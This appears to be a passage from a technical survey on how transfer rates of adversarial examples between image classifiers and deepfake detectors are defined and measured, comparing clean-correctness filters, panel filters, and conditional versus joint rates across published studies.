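This may account for some of the study's findings on training data. Under CW-EOT, transfer was 19.03 percentage points higher between detectors trained on the same type of manipulation than between detectors trained on different types. Two detectors with the same training data probably detect many of the same images, so fewer of the images counted for them would have zero loss. When the training data differ, the source is more likely to miss images that the target detects. The difference was only 3.19 points under AutoAttack,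 the study's other attack, but AutoAttack's transfer rates were lower overall. Recalculating the rates using only images that both detectors classify correctly would show how much of the 19-point difference remains.

An attacker without true labels can push an image away from the class that the source model predicts. If that prediction is wrong, the attack sometimes pushes the image towards its true class. A source-correct or both-correct filter removes all images that the source model misclassifies.

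### Requiring every model to be right

A panel filter keeps only the images that every model in the study classifies correctly. Suppose the experimenter in the worked example adds a third, weaker model. This model correctly classifies 500 of the 700 images that both original models classify correctly, and the target misclassifies 150 of those 500 after the attack. The transfer rate for the original pair falls from 37.0% to 150/500 = 30.0%, although neither model has changed and the adversarial images are the same.

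The rate falls because the attack had succeeded on 109 of the 200 dropped images, or 54.5%. It could have risen instead. With 259 successes among 700 images and 200 images to drop, the new rate could lie anywhere from 59/500 = 11.8% to 259/500 = 51.8%. But a fall is more likely, because the images that a weak model gets wrong probably include many fragile ones, whose predicted labels change easily even under ordinary noise. An image that every model gets right probably shows its object clearly, so a panel filter favours images that are easy to classify and harder to attack.

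In return, the filter simplifies the results. Both models in every pair classify every clean image correctly, so the error rate, the label-change rate and the three filtered rates are equal. An attack that does nothing scores zero against every target. All pairs also use the same images, so differences between pairs cannot come from clean errors or different images.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared transfer in both directions between models, using only images that all the examined models classified correctly. Images made with an iterated attack on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but images made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. (Their text gives 19.1% for the second figure, but their table lists that number under the one-step attack.) If they had only required the source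 model to be correct, part of the gap could have come from differences in how often the target models misclassify the original images. With their stricter filter, the gap must come from the attack and the models' responses to it.

Dong and colleagues applied a panel filter to seven models, and their results also show no floor. Their least vulnerable target was an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other models to the training data. Images made on Inception-v3 fooled it 4.1% of the time with I-FGSM and 7.8% with MI-FGSM, so momentum nearly doubled the rate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which has no stated filter, the same two attacks scored about 40% on the adversarially trained network. The networks and source models differ, so the filter may not explain the whole difference, but a rate as low as 4% is possible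 only if the target misclassifies very few clean images.

### The costs of a shared image set

The 30.0% in the extended example depends on all three models, although it describes an attack from one model on another. Another laboratory could test the same pair with a different third model and get a different rate, and both rates would be correct. A reader also can't convert a panel rate into a target-correct rate. The panel contains 500 of the 750 images that the target gets right, and the published figure excludes the results for the other 250. With 150 known successes, the target-correct rate could be anything from 150/750 = 20.0% to 400/750 = 53.3%. Even calculating this range requires knowing how many images failed the filter, which can't be worked out from the size of the final sample, often 1,000 or 5,000.

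The filter also affects accurate models more than weak ones. Suppose that the third model is right on 550 of the 1,000 images. The 500 images that the panel keeps are 91% of those the third model gets right, but only 62.5% of those the source gets right. The experimenter therefore tests an accurate target only on images that even the weakest model gets right, but tests the weakest model on nearly all the images it classifies correctly, including those it only just gets right. The comparison on the 500 shared images is fair, but the results are a poor guide to how often an attack would break each model's correct answers in ordinary use. They probably overstate robustness most for the accurate models.

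With a large panel, this filter can also leave too few images. If ten models are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes, all ten are right on only 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of images. That would leave about 5,400 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but only about 107 of a set of 1,000. Real models share many of their mistakes, so more images usually remain, up to 80% if all ten misclassify exactly the same ones. The share that remains can't exceed the accuracy of the least accurate model.

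The filter helps less with targeted attacks, because models rarely assign the target class to an unmodified image. It still favors easy images, which can change the measured rate. The shared image set remains useful for comparing pairs of models.

A clean-correctness filter also can't show why an attack worked. A strong enough distortion can damage an image's visible content and cause errors in many models, even if those models share no particular weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* therefore uses three controls besides the panel filter: a pixel-change limit of 4/255 in its primary test, instead of the usual 16/255; targeted attacks; and transfer between ordinary and robust models of the same architecture.

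Some of the defences in that work add random noise to an image and then remove it, so the same clean image can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the experimenter checks each clean image only once, a few later errors will have nothing to do with the attack, and even an attack with no effect will have a small measured transfer rate.

### Panel filters in published work

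Panel filters have been common in ImageNet studies since Liu and colleagues used one in 2016. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives a reason similar to theirs, that attacking an already misclassified image is less meaningful. Lin, Song and colleagues later used a panel filter in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Li, Guo and colleagues used one in TA-Bench, their benchmark for comparing more than 30 attack methods, presented in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023).

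| Study | ImageNet validation images | Models that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | All five |
| Dong and colleagues | 1,000 | All seven |
| *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* | 5,000 | All seven |
| Wu and colleagues | 5,000 in each experiment | All models in that experiment |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | "Almost" correct on all tested models |
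| Li, Guo and colleagues | 5,000 | All victim models |

Both studies with seven models list the same four ordinary networks and three networks with ensemble adversarial training. The same images would pass both filters if the weights and preprocessing were also the same, which makes the two studies' results easier to compare than most. Their perturbation limits are also close, at 16 and 15 levels out of 255. Lin and colleagues replaced ResNet-152 with ResNet-101, which is enough to change the set of eligible images.

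Wu and colleagues selected images separately for each experiment, so the image set could change within a single paper. They said they used 5,000 images instead of the full validation set to save computing time. One experiment compared six networks in pairs. Another attacked VGG-19 from a wide range of source models to see how a source's size and accuracy affect transfer. A pair of models that appeared in both experiments could have different transfer rates because the other models, and therefore the selected images, differed.

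They describe this filter only for ImageNet. Their models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had clean accuracies from 76.9% for the old LeNet design to 94.2% for a DenseNet. Without a similar filter, LeNet's error rate would be 23.1% before any attack.

### "All" and "almost"

Dong and colleagues say that their seven models classify all 1,000 images correctly. Lin and colleagues describe their images as "almost correctly classified by all the testing models". This presumably means that each model classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the floor is small but not zero.

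As with the plain error rate, mistakes that the target already made on clean images matter most for weak attacks. Suppose a target misclassifies 5% of the clean images and still misclassifies all of them after the attack. A reported error rate of 10% then corresponds to a target-correct rate of (10% − 5%)/95% = 5.3%, so excluding the old mistakes nearly halves the rate. Lin and colleagues' strongest attack had an average success rate of 93.5% against adversarially trained models, which the same correction would lower to 93.2%.

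The larger uncertainty is which models "all" covers. Besides their seven main networks, Lin and colleagues tested further defences, including a denoiser, image compression and randomised smoothing. If their filter covered only the seven networks, any of these defences could misclassify more of the same 1,000 clean images than those networks do. A table of clean accuracies for every target would settle the question.

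### TA-Bench and the choice to report accuracy

TA-Bench uses ten main victim models: five convolutional networks, four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Li, Guo and colleagues drew their 5,000 images at random from those that every victim classifies correctly. They said they would publish the filenames, which would let later researchers use the same images instead of drawing new ones under a similar rule. Each victim also serves as a source model, and pixel changes are limited to 8/255.

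They report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images instead of a success rate, because a sensible success rate often requires every victim to classify the clean images correctly. Each new victim could therefore require a new selection of images, whereas accuracy can be measured for any model on the existing 5,000 images.

This solves a practical problem, but the new victim's figure means something different. The original ten models have 100% clean accuracy by construction, so 60% accuracy after the attack means the attack broke 40% of their correct answers. Suppose an eleventh model classifies 90% of the clean images correctly and the attack also breaks 40% of those. If it still gets the other images wrong, its accuracy after the attack is 0.9 × 60% = 54%. It looks six points more vulnerable than the others, entirely because of its errors on clean images. Reporting its clean accuracy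 would let readers correct for this.

Li, Guo and colleagues also measured the effect of preprocessing. A deployed ResNet-50, for example, normally resizes an image to 256 × 256 pixels and then crops the centre to 224 × 224, but many transfer experiments skip these steps. On adversarial images made with I-FGSM on ResNet-50, the victim models' average accuracy was 86.16% without the standard preprocessing and 87.79% with it. They concluded that skipping preprocessing overstates the models' vulnerability.

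Preprocessing can also make the filter unreliable. A model that classifies an image correctly after resizing and cropping may get the same clean image wrong without those steps. If Li, Guo and colleagues selected their images with the standard preprocessing, some of the 1.6-point difference could come from such errors. To avoid this, an experimenter has to select and test the images with the same preprocessing.

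### Filtering on the target alone

Images can't always be filtered by whether the source classifies them correctly. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, split ImageNet classes so that the source and target each learned 15 categories, with none in common. In one test, only the target's categories included snakes. The source had no correct label for a snake image, so CS and any source-correct or both-correct rate are undefined.

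Inkawhich and colleagues first ran the target model on ordinary images from the source model's categories and recorded its predictions. If the target often classified cats as leopards, for example, the attack pushed an image towards "cat" on the source so that the target might return "leopard". They started only from clean images that the target classified correctly, and reported both its error rate and the rate at which it returned the chosen class. Because of this filter, an error rate of zero means that the attack caused no errors. The paper gives the filter as the reason both rates lie between 0 and 1, but any proportion lies in that range with or without a filter.

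*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* uses the same filter. The researchers attacked the same 2,000 manipulated images on each of 60 detectors, all of which classify faces as real or manipulated. For each target, they counted only the images that it had detected as manipulated before the attack. They explain that this separates failures caused by the attack from existing detection errors, which makes it easier to compare targets with different clean performance.

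The detectors' clean performance differed greatly, with AUCs from 51% to 96% on a mixture of manipulation types. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated image higher than a random real one, so 50% is chance. Keeping only the images that all 60 detectors classified correctly would have been impractical. Even if each detector caught 90% of the 2,000 manipulated images, only about four would be caught by all 60 if their mistakes were independent.

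Filtering on the target has another advantage when there are many sources. Each target's denominator is the same for every source, so the researchers could also count the images on which at least one source's attack succeeded. A both-correct filter would have given each source its own set of images, making the results harder to combine.

Comparisons between targets are less reliable, because each target has its own set of images. A detector trained on face swaps may be tested mostly on swapped faces, and one trained on edited faces mostly on edited ones. If one type of manipulation is easier to hide than another, the rates will depend on that as well as on the detectors' robustness.

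The study says this conditioning is standard in robustness evaluation and cites *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), an earlier benchmark. The benchmark's formulas for tests on a second data set divide the number of successful attacks by a total for each combination of models and attack, then average the results. The notation doesn't specify whether that total excludes images the target had missed before the attack, so the formulas alone don't show that the two works use the same metric.

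### Recent studies that attack every image

Many recent studies do not use target-correct or panel filters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) divides successes by all the adversarial images the attack produced. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) runs every CIFAR-10 attack on all 10,000 test images, against 12 undefended and 66 defended models. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also attacks entire test sets, in 3,500 combinations of data set, perturbation size, source, target and attack.

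An experimenter who attacks every image and saves the clean predictions can still choose the denominator afterwards, and can apply several filters to report several rates from one run. This takes less computation than filtering in advance and repeating the attack when someone wants a different rate.

The lack of a filter also matters less for some conclusions than for others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses 2,000 ImageNet validation images, two from each class, and reports the targets' accuracy after the attack. With ordinary networks as both sources and targets, the average accuracy was 32.88%, an error rate of 67.12%. If we assume that every target had a clean accuracy of 80%, the target-correct rate (the error rate on images the target classified correctly before the attack) could be anywhere between 58.9% and 83.9%.

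That work's main finding is that adversarially trained sources produce images that transfer better than those from ordinary sources. Both kinds of source attack the same targets on the same images, so the targets' errors on clean images largely cancel in the comparison. These errors would not cancel in a comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained targets, because their clean accuracies can differ.

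## Counting only attacks that fooled the source model

The filters described so far use only predictions for clean images, so their denominators include images on which the attack failed to fool the source model. In the worked example, the attack fails on 75 of the 800 images that the source classified correctly, and the target misclassifies only 11 of those 75. If transfer means that an error on one model carries over to another, there is a case for excluding the 75 images, since the source made no error on them.

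A conditional transfer rate divides by the number of white-box successes, so it excludes attacks that failed on the source model. A joint transfer rate keeps every image in the denominator and counts as successes only those for which the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one on both models.

### Formulas and the questions they answer

Written as probabilities, where P(A | B) is the share of cases with B in which A also holds, the two rates are

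conditional rate = P(WT | CS, CT, WS) = N(CS, CT, WS, WT)/N(CS, CT, WS)

joint rate = P(CS, CT, WS, WT) = N(CS, CT, WS, WT)/N

Some authors drop CT from the conditional rate, and some drop CS as well, which gives three versions.

| Rate | Worked example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, both models right when clean | 252/630 = 40.0% | When the attack breaks a correct prediction on the source, how often does it also break one on the target? |
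| Conditional, source right when clean | (252 + 91)/(630 + 95) = 343/725 = 47.3% | If an attacker submits only images that worked on the source, how often is the target wrong? |
| Conditional, any source error | (252 + 91 + 25 + 145)/925 = 513/925 = 55.5% | When the source is wrong on an adversarial image, how often is the target wrong too? |
| Joint | 252/1,000 = 25.2% | On what share of all images does the attack break correct predictions on both models? |

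The survey by Gu and colleagues gives "fooling rate" two meanings. One is the version that accepts any source error, which they write as Q/P and call the most popular measure of transfer. Their untargeted formula has no condition on the clean image, but their targeted formula requires the source model to classify it correctly.

Without that condition, an attack that does nothing can score higher than a real one. Suppose an attack returns every image unchanged. The source is then wrong only on its 200 clean errors, and the target is wrong on 150 of those, so Q/P is 75%. The real attack in the example scores only 55.5%, even though it fools the source on 725 more images. This happens because the two models share many of their ordinary mistakes. With CS in the condition, the attack that does nothing has no successes, so the denominator is zero and its rate is undefined.

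The joint rate is a product of three shares:

P(CS, CT, WS, WT) = P(CS, CT) × P(WS | CS, CT) × P(WT | CS, CT, WS)

25.2% = 70% × 90% × 40%

Both models are right on 70% of the clean images. The attack fools the source on 90% of these images, and 40% of those successes transfer to the target. The both-correct rate is the average of the 40% rate when the attack fools the source and the 10% rate when it doesn't, weighted by how common each case is: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37.0%. When an attack almost always fools the source, the both-correct and conditional rates are nearly equal.

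### Two tables from 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported both a conditional rate and a plain error rate for the same pairs of models. They used four ImageNet classifiers, labelled A to D. A and B are both Inception-v3, trained from different random weights and with the images in a different order. C is Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and D is Inception-v4. For each source model and attack, they altered 1,000 randomly chosen images by at most 16 levels out of 255.

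They measured the conditional rate as the share of images the target misclassified, among those the source classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. They did not require the target to classify the clean image correctly, so the corresponding figure in the worked example is 47.3%.

The next table shows their results for three attacks. FGSM takes one step. The basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM, takes 20 steps of one level each. The least-likely-class method also takes 20 steps, but moves the image towards the class to which the source model gives the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for all three. "Cond." is the conditional rate and "Error" is the error rate over all 1,000 images, both as percentages.

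| Source → target | FGSM: cond. | FGSM: error | Basic iterative: cond. | Basic iterative: error | Least-likely class: cond. | Least-likely class: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 56 | 52 | 46 | 51 | 13 | 32 |
| A → C | 58 | 53 | 45 | 50 | 13 | 31 |
| A → D | 47 | 45 | 33 | 42 | 9 | 27 |
| B → A | 58 | 52 | 41 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| B → C | 59 | 54 | 40 | 51 | 13 | 34 |
| B → D | 51 | 48 | 30 | 43 | 10 | 29 |
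| C → A | 56 | 53 | 44 | 47 | 12 | 31 |
| C → B | 58 | 55 | 44 | 46 | 11 | 30 |
| C → D | 52 | 50 | 32 | 40 | 9 | 28 |
| D → A | 50 | 47 | 35 | 43 | 12 | 30 |
| D → B | 54 | 51 | 39 | 46 | 13 | 31 |
| D → C | 52 | 49 | 37 | 45 | 13 | 31 |
| **Mean** | **54.3** | **50.8** | **38.8** | **46.2** | **11.9** | **30.8** |

The attacks rank in the same order on both measures. In all twelve pairs, FGSM comes first and the least-likely-class method last. Kurakin and colleagues remark that the error rate behaves like the transfer rate.

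The sizes of the gaps do change between the two rates. FGSM leads the basic iterative method by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the conditional rate but only 4.6 on the error rate. For transfer from A to B, the lead shrinks from ten points to one, which is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. FGSM's mean is 4.6 times that of the least-likely-class method on the conditional rate and 1.7 times on the error rate. A reader who saw only the conditional rates would conclude that iterated attacks transfer far worse than FGSM, but might call the basic method and FGSM roughly equal after seeing only the error rates.

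Mistakes that the target would make without any attack explain much of the difference. Standard Inception-v3 had a clean accuracy of about 78%, so an error rate of 32% on B is only about ten points above B's error rate on clean images. The conditional rate excludes most of these mistakes because the source must classify the clean image correctly, and the source and target get many of the same images wrong.

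Some of B's errors on clean images still count as transfers, however. Suppose B already misclassified 6% of the images that A got right (an invented figure), and that all those mistakes survive the attack. The least-likely-class method fools A on nearly every image, so requiring both models to classify the clean image correctly would lower its transfer rate from 13% to (13% − 6%)/94% = 7.4%. The same correction would lower FGSM's rate only from 56% to 53%. The published conditional rates may therefore understate how much better FGSM transfers than the least-likely-class method.

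Kurakin and colleagues also scored the attacks by whether the true class fell outside the model's top five. The order again stays the same in every pair, but FGSM's conditional rate averages 43.8% and its error rate 25.9%. FGSM fooled its own source on only 40% to 55% of images under this stricter criterion, so the conditional rate leaves out about half of its attempts.

They matched each measure to a different attacker. The conditional rate applies to an attacker who first tests adversarial images on the source model and sends only those that work. The error rate applies to one who alters every available image and wants as many errors as possible. The first attacker needs enough images to choose from, but someone who must get one particular photograph past a classifier can't replace it with an easier one.

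The paper concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice for attacking an unknown model, but later iterated attacks transfer better. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding momentum was enough for the iterated attack to beat FGSM on VGG-16.

### How a weaker attack can score higher

Kurakin and colleagues found that the attacks with the highest success rates against the source model had the lowest transfer rates, and suggested that there might be an inverse relationship. Part of such a relationship can come from the denominator, which includes only attacks that fooled the source model.

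Suppose the source and target models both classify all 1,000 test images correctly. A weak attack fools the source on 500 images, and 300 of those adversarial images also fool the target. A strong attack fools the source on all 1,000, and 450 of those also fool the target. The conditional rate, which counts only the images that fooled the source, is 60% for the weak attack and 45% for the strong one. Over all 1,000 images, however, the weak attack fools both models on 30% and the strong one on 45%.

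A reversal like this happens only when the weak attack's lead in conditional rate is proportionally smaller than the strong attack's lead in fooling the source. Here, the weak attack's conditional rate is 1.33 times the strong attack's, but the strong attack fools the source twice as often, so its joint rate is higher.

The plain error rate could still favour the weak attack, because it also counts images that fool the target but not the source. The weak attack fails to fool the source on 500 images, and if more than 150 of those fooled the target, its error rate would exceed 45%. In the main worked example, images that fail on the source fool the target only 10% of the time when both models classify the clean image correctly. At that rate, the 500 images would add 50 errors and bring the weak attack's error rate to 35%.

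The weak attack's 60% is also measured on easier images. An attack that barely works will succeed mostly on fragile images, which the target model probably misclassifies more easily too. The following breakdown of the same totals assumes that half the images are fragile and half are sturdy, with labels that are hard to change.

| Images (invented data) | Number | Weak attack: fools source | Weak attack: also fools target | Strong attack: fools source | Strong attack: also fools target |
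|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 500 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 325 (65%) |
| Sturdy | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 125 (25%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **500** | **300 (60%)** | **1,000** | **450 (45%)** |

The strong attack transfers more often on the fragile images, where the two attacks can be compared directly. Its conditional rate is lower only because it also fools the source on 500 sturdy images, most of which don't transfer. Making an attack stronger can therefore lower its measured transfer rate without making any image less likely to transfer.

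An experimenter can reduce this problem by calculating both conditional rates only on images where both attacks fooled the source model, which gives 60% and 65% in the example. This compares the attacks on the same images, but it does not measure how well they transfer on sturdy images.

An attacker can benefit from this selection. With one attempt and a free choice of image, they would succeed 60% of the time by sending a weak-attack image that had fooled the source model, and 45% of the time by sending a strong-attack image that had fooled it. If they used the weak attack to find fragile images and then sent the strong version of one, they would succeed 65% of the time.

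### How much selection could explain in the 2016 results

The error-rate table in Kurakin and colleagues' paper also includes the source models, so we can roughly estimate how many images each conditional rate is based on. Model A's error rates were 65% for FGSM, 78% for the basic iterative method and 100% for the least-likely-class method. If A misclassified 22% of the clean images and stayed wrong on all of them, subtracting 22 points gives the share of images that A classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. Multiplying that share by the conditional rate gives the share of images on which the attack fooled A and B was also wrong.

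| Attack, A → B | Breaks a correct prediction on A (estimate) | Conditional rate | Fools A, and B is also wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43% | 56% | 24% |
| Basic iterative | 56% | 46% | 26% |
| Least-likely class | 78% | 13% | 10% |

FGSM's ten-point lead over the basic method disappears in the last column. The basic method fooled A on more images than FGSM did, but fooled both models on about as many. Its extra successes may have been on images that are harder to attack, which could explain its lower conditional rate. The estimates are too rough to show that the basic method is ahead, because the published rates are rounded and the two tables may use different random draws of images. FGSM still leads in ten of the twelve pairs under the same calculation, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

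Failure to fool the source model can't explain the least-likely-class result. That attack fooled A on almost every image, including nearly all of those on which FGSM succeeded, yet it fooled both models on fewer than half as many images as FGSM did. Its perturbations must therefore transfer less often on many of the same images. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks fit the source's parameters too closely. The objective may matter too, because this method aims for one particular class, while the other two only have to move the image away from the true class.

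Selection also matters little when an attack's success on the source hardly changes. Kurakin and colleagues found that raising the perturbation limit from 8 to 16 levels increased the number of white-box successes by less than 1% for each method, but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%. The conditional rate rose because more images transferred while the denominator stayed almost the same.

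### Targeted attacks that miss on their own source

White-box success is a much stricter condition for targeted attacks, because the source model has to return the chosen class. *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) uses only targeted attacks, but reports both how often the target model returns the chosen class and how often it returns any wrong label. It gives each rate for all attacks and for only those that succeeded on the source model. It uses only images that both models classify correctly when clean.

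The conditional rates were introduced for attackers who want the best chance of success in a limited number of attempts. But an attacker who can't query the target model doesn't know which clean images it classifies correctly, so in practice that attacker's success rate would be closer to the rate that requires only the source model to classify the clean image correctly.

The Activation Attack changes an image so that its activations (the numbers output by a chosen layer of the source model) move towards those of an image from the target class. The next table compares it with three attacks that use the source model's final output. The source model is VGG-19 and the target model is ResNet-50, and both read house numbers in SVHN, a set of street-view photographs.

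| Attack | Any wrong label: all images | Any wrong label: conditional | Target class: all images | Target class: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated targeted attack | 80.8% | 82.6% | 74.1% | 81.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.5% | 84.1% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Iterated attack with momentum | 89.0% | 89.8% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Activation Attack | 92.3% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 86.7% |

Counting only attacks that fooled the source model raises the transfer rate by less than two points when any wrong label counts, but by three to eight points when the label has to be the target class. The attacks must almost always have caused some error on the source, but missed the target class more often. The iterated targeted attack produced the target class on transfer for 74.1% of all images, and for 81.1% of the images where it had also done so on the source. The transfers in the second figure are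 all included in the first, so the attack reached its target class on the source for at most 74.1/81.1 = 91% of images.

In Inkawhich and colleagues' tests on 15 pairs of SVHN models, the three baselines and the best Activation Attack rank in the same order whether the rate is computed over all attacks or only those that fooled the source model. This holds both for causing any error and for producing the target class, but the order differs between these two criteria. The momentum attack ranks second in the table for causing any error and last for producing the target class.

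These attacks were all quite effective on the source model. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack caused some error on its DenseNet-121 source for 98.1% of images but produced the target class for only 20.1%, while the momentum attack produced it for 99.99%. A targeted transfer rate that counted only images successfully attacked on the source would therefore cover about one image in five for the Activation Attack and nearly all images for the momentum attack. Any selection effect could then be large, and comparing the two attacks by their conditional rates alone wouldn't be fair.

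Attacks on internal layers can produce the target class on the target model without producing it on the source, and a conditional rate leaves those successes out. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, note that an earlier attack on a single internal layer does not reliably reach the target class on its source. With ResNet-50 as the source, that attack still reached the target class on DenseNet-121 in 19.4% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for a momentum attack on the output layer. When they added the source's final output to the objective, the rate rose to 40.3%, but the share of attempts that caused any error fell from 90.3% to 84.4%.

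That work reports only rates over all the images that both models classify correctly. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) does the same in its main text and plots the conditional rates in an appendix. Counting all these images seems the better choice for attacks that don't try to fool the source's final layer, because they can transfer without fooling the source model.

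### The case for a joint rate

In *TRS* (2021), Yang and colleagues say an untargeted attack transfers when both models classify the clean image correctly and the adversarial one incorrectly. Their transfer rate is the probability of that event, so it is a joint rate. They wanted to train ensembles (groups of models that decide together) whose members seldom fail on the same image, and a joint rate measures these shared failures directly.

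It also suits their mathematics. For a targeted attack, with the corresponding joint event, they prove a lower bound of the form

joint rate ≥ (1 − α) − (η₁ + η₂) − R − k·√(2 − 2c)

The attack produces the target class on the source model with probability at least 1 − α, and η₁ and η₂ are the source and target models' error rates on clean inputs. c is the smallest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients. If the gradients always point the same way, c equals 1 and the last term is zero. R and k depend on the perturbation limit, the attack's strength and the models' losses, gradients and smoothness.

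A joint event fails if any of its conditions fails, so a lower bound on its probability can subtract a separate term for each condition's chance of failing. A bound on the conditional rate would also have to account for how often the attack fools the source model, since that is the denominator.

Such bounds are weak for inaccurate models. In the worked example, the source is wrong on 20% of clean images and the target on 25%, while the source is right on 7.5% of adversarial images and the target on 47.6%. Subtracting all four from 100% gives a bound of −0.1%, although the actual joint rate is 25.2%. *TRS* reduces this problem by focusing on well-trained models with low clean error.

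### The case for a conditional rate

In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) object that a joint rate depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works on the source. They therefore divide by N(CS, CT, WS), which they say isolates transfer better and allows fairer comparisons between settings. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, repeats the definition and argument a year later.

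The factorisation supports the objection. If the share of clean images that both models classify correctly rose from 70% to 80% in the worked example and nothing else changed, the joint rate would rise from 25.2% to 28.8%, even though white-box successes would transfer at the same rate.

The gap between the joint and conditional rates depends on the data set. The SVHN versions of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 each have about 96.4% clean accuracy, so both classify at least 92.9% of images correctly. If an attack fools the source on 99% of those images, the joint rate is at least 92% of the conditional rate. For two Inception-v3 networks with 78% accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images that both classify correctly is between 56% and 78%. FGSM fooled network A on roughly 55% of the images that network A classified correctly. If it also fools network A on 55% of the images that both models classify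 correctly, the joint rate is about 31% to 43% of the conditional rate.

But the three factors are not independent. When an attack's success on the source model changes, so does the set of images included in the conditional rate, so dividing by the number of successes doesn't remove the influence of attack strength.

This could affect the main observation behind *LOTOS*. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a limit on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. Tighter limits made the individual networks more robust but raised the average conditional transfer rate between them. They conclude that the limits make the networks more alike, which could cancel some of the robustness gain in an ensemble.

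A more robust source is harder to fool, so the remaining white-box successes may include a larger share of fragile images. Suppose an attack fools the source on all 1,000 images and transfers on 300 of the 500 fragile ones and 100 of the 500 sturdy ones. Under tighter limits, it then fools the source only on the 500 fragile images, and 250 of those transfer. The conditional rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though the networks have not become more alike in any way that helps the attacker. Transfer on the fragile images falls from 60% to 50%, and the joint rate falls from 40% to 25%.

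The theoretical argument in *LOTOS* doesn't rule this out. If both models' losses can change by at most L times the size of the input change, and the perturbation is no larger than ε, then

|source loss − target loss| on adversarial images ≤ 2Lε + |source loss − target loss| on clean images

where each loss is an average over images. A smaller L forces the two losses closer together, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take as a possible sign of more transfer. But the losses are also close when the attack fails on both models, and a small L makes that more likely too.

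The two definitions may also make the findings on smoothness look more contradictory than they are. *TRS* concludes that smooth models with dissimilar gradients have low transfer, while *LOTOS* finds more transfer between smoother models. *TRS* measures smoothness by how quickly the gradient changes and *LOTOS* by how quickly the output changes, and only *TRS* also requires dissimilar gradients. Even without those differences, both could be right, because greater robustness can lower the joint rate while raising the conditional one.

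The *LOTOS* experiment could test for selection by measuring transfer only on images where the attack fools the source model at every limit. If transfer still rose within this fixed group, a change in the mix of images could not be the cause.

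## Small fixed image sets and the NIPS 2017 images

Holding the images fixed also makes separate studies easier to compare, and researchers have long tested new attacks on the same small sets. The best-known set comes from a competition on adversarial attacks and defences that Google Brain organised for the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. Many papers call it the ImageNet-compatible dataset because its photographs have ImageNet labels but do not come from ImageNet.

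### Where the images came from

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers chose the images. They wanted a well-known task, so that participants could reuse existing classifiers, but with new images that nobody was likely to have overfitted to. They collected images that had never appeared in a public data set, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and then checked the labels by hand. They gave participants 1,000 images, the DEV set, for developing their entries, and kept another 5,000, the FINAL set, secret for the final scoring.

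Later papers mostly use the 1,000 DEV images, and Wang and colleagues still chose them for their benchmark in February 2026. Each image is 299 × 299 pixels and has a true label and, for targeted attacks, a target class. In all papers that use these target classes, the attacks therefore aim for the same wrong label on a given image. If the list contains many easy pairs of true label and target class, such as two similar breeds of dog, every targeted rate measured with it will be somewhat high.

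*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced a network used as a baseline defence in the competition, gives a different origin for the test data, describing it as an intentionally "easy" subset of ImageNet. The organisers' account is more credible because they collected the images themselves. But "easy" fits their procedure well, since an image normally entered the set with a label that a classifier had proposed and a person had accepted.

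The organisers' description of the data doesn't name that classifier. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on a follow-up competition, describes the labelling in almost the same words but with "classifiers" in the plural. If several classifiers had to agree on a label, the collection worked much like a panel filter. If only one was used, the set may favour images that suit that model.

### What the competition scored

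The score of an untargeted attack was

score = (1/D) × Σ N(WT)/N

where the sum runs over D defences. This is the plain error rate, ordinary mistakes included, averaged over many targets. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks, and a targeted attack's score was the share of predictions that matched the target class.

TSAIL, a team that included Dong, won the untargeted track with the momentum attack. The attack scored 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the one-step FGSM baseline. TSAIL's raw score was 410,363 points, which implies a maximum of 525,000 (5,000 images times 105 defences).

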